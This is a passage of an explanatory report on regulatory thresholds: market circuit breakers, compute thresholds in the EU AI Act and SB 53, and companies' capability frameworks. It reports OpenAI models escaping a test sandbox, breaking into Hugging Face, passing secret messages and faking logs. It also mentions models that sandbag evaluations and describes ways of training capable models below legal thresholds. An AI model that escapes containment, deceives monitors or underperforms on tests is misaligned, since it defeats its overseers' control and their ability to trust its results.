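Jian and colleagues looked for the effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index fell towards a trigger, ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price move would be downward changed little, but sudden price jumps and a halt became more likely. Demand for immediate trades also rose, while the supply of offers to meet it did not.

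The researchers then examined a period without the rule when the index also fell far enough to have triggered a halt. In that period, the distance to the same level did not affect the chance of a jump. This is more direct evidence than the American futures data that the circuit breaker was the cause. But the rule lasted only four trading days, with halts on two of them, so anything else unusual about those days could have affected the result.

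### Four halts in March 2020

The American market reached the 7% trigger on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, but did not reach 13% on any of them.

| Date | Time of the halt | Fall at the day's lowest point | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

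In 2016 an advisory subcommittee recommended raising the first trigger to 10%, citing signs from China that selling grew stronger near 7%. After the March 2020 halts, the MWCB Working Group looked for this effect by comparing the triggers with the index's lowest point each day. On March 11 the index fell as much as 6.07% but did not reach 7%. On the four halt days it kept falling after trading resumed but did not reach 13%, though it came within a percentage point on March 16. The group concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at either level, and the one member who had also sat on the 2016 subcommittee agreed.

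This comparison covers five days and is not a statistical test. The index fell at least 6% on all five, and on four it went on to 7%. A magnet effect would produce that pattern, but so would heavy selling caused by the pandemic. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, including the one on March 16, which came after one second. Before each of these three, index futures had fallen overnight by the 5% maximum their exchange allowed, so much of the selling pressure had built up before the opening. The market approached the trigger gradually only on March 18, over about two hours.

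Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) used more detailed data on trades and quotes from March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rush to sell. Exchanges have an interest in defending a rule they run, but this finding is better evidence against a magnet effect at 7% than the daily lows are.

The working group thought the halts had calmed the market, because volatility fell afterwards. The market regulator, the SEC, was less sure when it made the rule permanent in 2022. Volatility is normally highest at the opening and falls through the day, so a fall after a morning halt proves little (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2022). The regulator saw no sign that the halts had harmed the market. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*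 found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after trading resumed, but so did purchases of the hardest-hit shares.

### When a trigger attracts and when it repels

A company that crosses a tax-enforcement or asset threshold bears the consequences itself, so it has a reason to stay below. A trading halt affects everyone who still wants to trade, including people who sold nothing, but traders who have already sold escape it. Traders therefore gain little by holding back to keep the market open, and may rush to sell before a halt. Export controls can create a similar rush to buy, which is why American officials gave Chinese chip buyers little warning of the 2022 limits.

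The rush also happens only if many people sell at about the same time, since one seller can rarely move a whole index. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such selling to a bank run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank. In both cases, people have a reason to leave early because they expect others to.

The distance between the levels and the length of the next halt probably matter as well.

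| Market and date | First halt | Next level | Time from reopening to next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 27, 1997 | 30 minutes at 4.5% | Closed for the day at 7.2% | 24 minutes |
| China, January 4, 2016 | 15 minutes at 5% | Closed for the day at 7% | About 6 minutes |
| China, January 7, 2016 | 15 minutes at 5% | Closed for the day at 7% | About 1 minute |
| United States, four days in March 2020 | 15 minutes at 7% | Another 15 minutes at 13% | Not reached |

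In 1997 and in China, the next level was less than three percentage points away, and reaching it ended the trading day. In March 2020 it was six percentage points away and would have stopped trading for only 15 minutes. Because the distance and the length of the halt differed together, we can't tell from these cases which mattered more. In Chen and colleagues' model, the effect weakens when less of the day remains, which suggests that length matters. The American level most like China's 7% is 20%, but the working group drew no conclusion about it because the market has never come near it under the current rule.

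Hui Chen, one of the paper's authors, told Vereckey that a trigger should also be wide relative to the market's normal swings. Since 1962 the S&P 500 had fallen 7% or more below its previous close on only 16 days. China's market is more volatile, yet its first trigger was tighter. But a wide trigger can miss the events it is meant for. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, without reaching the 10% trigger then in force. Regulators lowered the levels to 7%, 13% and 20% two years later.

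A halt could also be triggered by something other than a price fall. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a model that using volatility as the trigger instead of price weakens the magnet effect. Chen wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading, and he saw no obvious ones as the market approached its triggers in March 2020. Such signs are harder to define than a 7% fall, and traders would struggle to tell how close a halt was. The working group kept the existing design partly because traders already understood it.

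## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers cannot measure the danger of an AI model as directly as a fall in a share index, so they have to rely on a proxy. The European Union and several American states have chosen training compute.

Developers know roughly how much compute a model will take before they train it, but they can't test its abilities until it exists. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations (36 followed by 24 zeros). Training compute is also a rough guide to ability, because models improve fairly predictably as developers use more of it, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and related to the risk, and that compute currently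 meets these criteria best. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call such thresholds simple and clean but imprecise.

### What each line triggers

Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its test results or the number of businesses that use it. A developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁴ operations therefore can't be certain of avoiding these duties.

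The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set another threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times as high and adds a revenue threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains what each threshold triggers.

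| Law and developer | Compute line | Yearly revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Any | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| SB 53, frontier developer | 10²⁶ | Any | A short public report on each model, incident reports |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

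SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold, so a developer can't stay under it by booking sales through an affiliate. But the law counts only the previous calendar year's revenue, so a start-up whose revenue rises from $200 million to $2 billion during 2026 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2027. A longer delay of the same kind let Silicon Valley Bank outgrow its safeguards.

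An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The higher threshold exempted a developer with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from most of the duties, even though its size, models and records had not changed. Italian traders were affected in the same way when the government raised the flat-tax limit.

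New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while SB 53 normally gives them 15 days. Illinois has since enacted a third law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI has proposed writing these state laws into federal law and then barring states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

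### How many models are above the lines

Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and none known to exceed 10²⁶. Forecasters in 2025 expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

Nobody can check these forecasts properly, because the leading developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses outside estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If the second figure is right, OpenAI's main model was about a third below California's threshold when the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025.

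### Ways to build a capable model below a line

A developer can reach a given level of ability with less training compute, or with compute that a law does not count.

| Route | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the original developer | Counts | Counts |
| Training on a larger model's outputs | Counts the compute that produced the outputs, but not clearly the larger model's own training | Not mentioned |
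| More computation at use time | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training spread over small clusters | Counts, if officials learn of it | Counts, if officials learn of it |
| Better algorithms | No adjustment | No adjustment |

Most training compute goes into pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Fine-tuning then improves it at particular tasks. If only pre-training counted, a developer could stop it just below a threshold and keep improving the model through fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos found this gap in a 2023 US executive order, which required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations but did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, because at about that level it measurably raised a model's general performance, by around 2%. President Trump revoked the order in January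 2025. SB 53 counts later training as well as pre-training, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning is above its threshold.

Even a complete count of training compute can understate a model's ability, because some kinds of training improve a model more per operation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason through problems step by step. This training greatly improved the model at mathematics and coding, but it probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, so it would have added little to the total.

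#### Learning from a larger model

Distillation means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this is a small part of what the new model gains from the old one.

Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, to write a trillion tokens of training text. Generating this text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10²³ in all. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the text takes another 4 × 10²³. The total is about an eighth of the EU threshold, excluding the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations Meta used to train Llama.

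New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of computing. The rule would not have covered this example, because Llama 3.1 was itself trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

#### Spending more when the model is in use

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it work longer on each problem, or have it try many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for each answer can replace roughly 99% of the training compute. Within limits, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶.

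The developer pays this extra cost for every answer, so a company that serves millions of people asking for recipes and emails would rather pay once for a better model. But someone looking for one serious flaw in a bank's software might pay a thousand times the usual price for an answer. This approach therefore suits some of the uses that worry lawmakers most.

#### Splitting the hardware

Spreading a training run over many small clusters makes it easier to hide. Satellite images and electricity use reveal a large data centre, but a few servers in an ordinary building attract little attention. Spreading the run does not reduce the number of operations, so it does not take the model below a compute threshold.

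Rahman simulated a wealthy developer training a model in secret while a regulator tracked every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The developer's clusters had ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, and training could take up to two years. Each group of chips trained its own copy of the model for a while before sharing results, which reduces traffic between sites but wastes more of the work as the number of copies grows.

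| Line the hidden run reaches | Hardware cost | Size of an equally good, well-planned run at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (a proposed international ban) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ (SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The values in the last column are smaller than those in the first at the higher thresholds because small clusters have little memory. This limit forces the developer to train a model that is too small for the amount of compute, so the developer gets less from each operation.

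This makes the method a poor choice for a developer that wants to escape today's laws. In the simulation, the developer uses $3.8 billion of hidden hardware to train a model that it could match openly, at one site, with about a fifth of the compute at which SB 53 starts to apply. In the EU case, too, the equivalent open run is below the threshold. The simulation looked for the cheapest way to reach a given number of operations, so a developer that aimed for quality could probably train a better model by spending more. Rahman also extrapolates from much smaller experiments, using assumptions that mostly disadvantage the evader, and the methods are improving.

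The results matter more for a treaty that bans large training runs, which is where Rahman's 16-chip limit comes from, than for the EU AI Act or SB 53, neither of which requires developers to register clusters. Under either law, a dishonest developer could use an ordinary data centre and report a false total, though SB 53 protects some of the employees who might expose it. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

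#### Needing less compute

Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability, so increasingly capable models can be trained below a fixed threshold. If they cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Inflation has the opposite effect on the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold, which covers more transactions each year.

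According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, covered any model likely to perform as well on benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This definition would have accounted for improvements in algorithms, but developers could no longer have used simple arithmetic to tell whether a planned model would be covered. The final bill left the definition out.

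The European Commission can change its training-compute threshold without a new law. In California, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, and the Department of Technology can only recommend, once a year, that they change it.

### Most Claude models of 2026 fall below 10²⁶

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI, and some had used far less compute than that, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He later clarified that the figures include training after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

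SB 53's compute threshold therefore misses some of the most capable models in the world. McCandlish did not name them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be above the threshold and that several versions of the smaller Opus are probably below it. If so, Anthropic would be a large frontier developer because of its largest models, but SB 53 would not require it to publish risk assessments for its models below the threshold.

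The disclosure does not show that Anthropic was avoiding the law. Developers already have a strong reason to save compute, because chips are expensive and any that training doesn't need can serve customers or run experiments. A company that cut a training run to escape a threshold would normally stop just below it, as in the developer model at the start. A model far below 10²⁶ does not fit that pattern.

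Anthropic also had little to gain from staying below the threshold. It supported SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish documents, and it has recommended a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models. That recommendation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any Claude model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and sold in Europe must already meet the stricter rules there. Efficiency still explains the disclosed facts better than an effort to avoid the threshold does.

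The disclosure also worries people who want to enforce an international pause by monitoring large data centres. backslashN argues that if a leading model needs less compute than they thought, unmonitored hardware could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on which abilities are dangerous, and that a model as capable as Fable may need around 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods.

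### What deliberate bunching would look like

A bunching study would need the training compute of every large model to see whether runs cluster between, for example, 9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. There are so few large models that two or three runs could create or remove such a cluster, just as a single bank could near the $100 billion line.

Outsiders' estimates of training compute are too rough to show whether a company has trimmed a run by 10%. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations each, but after the disclosure he considered a figure a quarter as large.

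Company records would be more informative. If a plan for 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations shrank to 9.8 × 10²⁵ soon after SB 53 passed, and the budget and chip supply had not changed, that would suggest the developer had cut compute to stay below the threshold. Chip logs or electricity bills that implied more compute than the developer had recorded would suggest under-reporting. It would also be suspicious if a developer used distillation or longer reasoning only for models that were about to cross a threshold. Nobody appears to have published evidence of any of these at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, but as long as developers keep their totals secret, that is only weak evidence that they aren't avoiding the thresholds.

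### Whether to lower the line to 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two thresholds.

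The main objection to a lower threshold is that it would cover smaller firms. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of trying to shape regulation in its own favour, and said the rush of state AI rules was harming start-ups. A tenfold cut in the compute threshold could make that problem worse. At the speed DeepSeek reached in training its V3 model, 10²⁵ operations take about 8.5 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that run costs about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, while a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $170 million.

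A fixed compliance cost also matters more for a smaller training run. In the developer model, a cost of $1 million would keep companies from crossing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations if they would otherwise exceed it by up to about 11%. For a threshold of 10²⁵, that figure rises to about 36%.

Anthropic's proposal avoids most of Sacks's objection because it would lower the compute threshold only for large developers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would have no new obligations, however much compute it used for training. The objection would be stronger if legislators replaced 10²⁶ with 10²⁵ throughout SB 53, because the law requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish reports and disclose incidents.

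#### Regulating companies instead of models

Another option is to regulate companies by size instead of training compute. A company cannot shrink its research budget as easily as it can trim one training run, and the budget also covers distillation, experiments and inference. The rule would also apply to models a developer uses internally and never sells. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several measures of size, including $500 million in yearly AI research spending, $1 billion in capital raised for AI and 500 employees, alongside a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

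But a small company can train a dangerous model, and a large one may make only harmless products. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below every compute threshold in these laws, so neither type of threshold reliably covers an efficient newcomer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar et al., 2025) made the recommendations that SB 53 tries to put into effect. LawAI, commenting on a draft of the report, agreed that combining compute with other measures is preferable to a threshold based on the developer alone. The legislature states in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

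SB 53 combines the two approaches, but its main duties apply only to developers above both thresholds, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one. The 2022 American chip limits worked the same way, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one specification to avoid them. A rule that applied above either threshold would be harder to avoid but would cover more companies that pose little risk.

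#### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as a cheap first filter. Regulators cannot examine every model, so they use compute to choose which ones to put through expensive tests. McCandlish still regards compute as important to AI research, but wants policy to also consider a model's abilities and how much AI is speeding up research.

A filter that sends harmless models on to testing can waste little effort, but a dangerous model that it misses isn't tested at all. This favours a low threshold with an easy exemption for harmless models, which is roughly the European design. California's filter, set at 10²⁶, now misses some of the models that most need testing. LawAI argues that any compute threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should make it quick and easy to update. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan,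 another Anthropic co-founder, considers a measure closer to ability.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped from the test environment to the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

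A state emergency official told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Accounts differ on which threshold mattered. McCandlish says reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold left the incident outside the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when the law passed. KQED instead points to the definition of a reportable incident. The emergency office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

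The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
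- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in does not fit any of the first three, because nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage on anything like that scale. More training compute would not have changed this.

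The fourth is less clear. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception to avoid monitoring. KQED says that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion may not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. If it doesn't apply, the answer depends on whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement, and on whether the models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

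The definition of an incident was therefore the larger obstacle, and the amount of compute could have decided the matter only for the fourth kind of incident. A threshold of 10²⁵ would not by itself have made the break-in clearly reportable. The legislature had also narrowed the definition of an incident in 2025 by limiting some kinds to those that cause actual harm.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 also set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶, with a lower one for modified versions of models already above it. If OpenAI's models and the models they were built from were all below 10²⁶, that law probably wouldn't have covered them either.

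In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On November 18, the state published recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that include wider incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as before release, and power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). They also call for baseline standards for all AI companies, which could give developers below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations some duties for the first time. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to send the legislature, by January 1, 2027, its first advice on whether to change the compute and revenue thresholds.

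## Capability thresholds that AI companies set and test for themselves

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets each decide what to put in it. The leading companies build their frameworks around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Better algorithms let a developer train a dangerous model below a compute threshold, but they don't help the developer avoid a threshold based on what the model can do.

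The company that built a model is usually the one that tests whether it has reached a capability threshold. The company chooses the tests, judges the results, and bears the cost of the safeguards if the model is over the threshold. Models can also lower their own scores, and researchers have found some that deliberately give wrong answers after reading that a high score will have unwelcome consequences.

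### The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and even during development if a model reaches Critical. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but still used its thresholds to judge a new model in September.

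Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. It instead committed to publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

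In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds for its regular tests, to give itself time to prepare. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

The three companies have set similar thresholds for weapons.

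| Company and threshold | What the model can do | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Protects the model against misuse and theft |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons | Protects the model against misuse and theft |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties | Secures the model and reviews the case for its safety before release |

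A Spanish company can read its revenue from its accounts, but an AI company has to judge whether its model gives "meaningful help". At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results and makes a recommendation, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could test its model less thoroughly, judge a borderline result generously or interpret its own rule narrowly.

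METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention not to underestimate a model's abilities among the features that companies' policies share. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. In biology tests, it counts a refusal as a correct answer so that refusals don't lower the model's score.

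Safeguards are a significant expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's most capable models during training and testing adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Safeguards also delay releases and block some legitimate customers.

A company can also have reasons to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. A model that finds software flaws better than any other is valuable to defenders, and announcing that it is dangerously capable also advertises it. After OpenAI asked California for stricter rules in August 2026, Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He added that the protections might be needed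 anyway.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to receive that label. In *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, its safety report on an earlier model, OpenAI had placed that model below the High threshold but predicted that others would soon cross it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests of whether a model can solve professional hacking puzzles, consistently exploit real flaws in web applications, and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI did not regard this as proof that the model was dangerous enough to need the High safeguards against misuse, because the simulated networks lacked active defenders and the web test covered only one kind of software. The model also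 solved none of the harder attack scenarios run by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI nevertheless applied the safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The tests also show that a model above a threshold can score only slightly higher than one below it. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be too inconsistent for the High label. On the web test, which measures consistency, it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 tasks with three attempts each). The gap was wider on the network test, where GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12.

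The dispute was about what else the High label required. The framework's entry for High cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) whenever OpenAI uses such a model widely inside the company, with no further condition. In a separate column explaining the risk, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around monitoring could undermine the company's other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

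The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

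The framework's text fits the Midas Project's reading better. Another entry already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High ability of any kind. If the cybersecurity requirement also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little. OpenAI also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments it can make in such a report, which suggests that it should have written one and argued the point there. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, had identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggers this kind of safeguard.

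In OpenAI's favour, the danger it described does depend on autonomy. A model that can break into computers but loses track of a task after an hour is much less likely to escape its developer's control. OpenAI also raised the ambiguity itself, in the document it published with the model.

But its evidence that the model lacked autonomy was weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks, and on its staff's judgement. The same system card reports that US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led public rankings for completing tasks alone.

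OpenAI also assumed that the model was above the cybersecurity threshold because it could not show otherwise, yet it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not show this either. Without the second assumption, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that it did not have. It was already monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a report on misalignment safeguards.

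OpenAI interpreted a rule with one threshold as having two, which made it easier to avoid, as with the 2022 chip limits. Nobody had a reliable way to measure whether a model met the second threshold. The company's motive is unclear because careless drafting in 2025 would have produced the same dispute, but the company noticed the problem only when the requirement was about to apply.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The question came up again in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on the same safeguards after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

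### Two companies that applied the trigger

Anthropic had acted on uncertain evidence nine months before OpenAI did. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters to block help with weapons and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model was above the weapons threshold, but it concluded that it could no longer rule out the danger. In one of its trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet.

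Applying the safeguards was a real burden that Anthropic could have avoided by waiting for clearer evidence. But it had prepared them in advance, so they did not delay the release. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet shortly before the release, by revising its policy so that the standard no longer covered theft by certain employees with access to the model's systems. A company that writes its own rules can accept that a model is above a threshold and change the safeguards that the threshold requires.

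OpenAI's decision about Astra, an unreleased model, was harder because some safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that early tests could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

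On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. It also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. In another test, on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two previously unknown ones. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to receive the Critical label under OpenAI's framework.

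The delays were substantial:

- OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It held back its largest planned run of this kind for longer and restarted it on August 28.
- On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The threshold does not account for all of this. OpenAI began the two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, and the company was under heavy public scrutiny throughout August. The decision that followed most directly from the threshold was to pause Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements.

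The pause was also narrower than the framework's wording suggests. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote stricter requirements at about the time it made its finding, and continued the work that met them. This complies with the rule if the new requirements count as the Critical standard, and OpenAI itself decided that they did. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. In late September 2026, it was still working on a framework for the written safety arguments it wanted before any large training run, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

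Even so, OpenAI found that its most valuable new model was over the highest threshold, and it gave up weeks of training as a result. A company determined to stay below the threshold would not have done that. Together, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra suggest that OpenAI is willing to report a dangerous ability but gives itself more latitude in deciding what it must then do.

### Teachers who graded their own students

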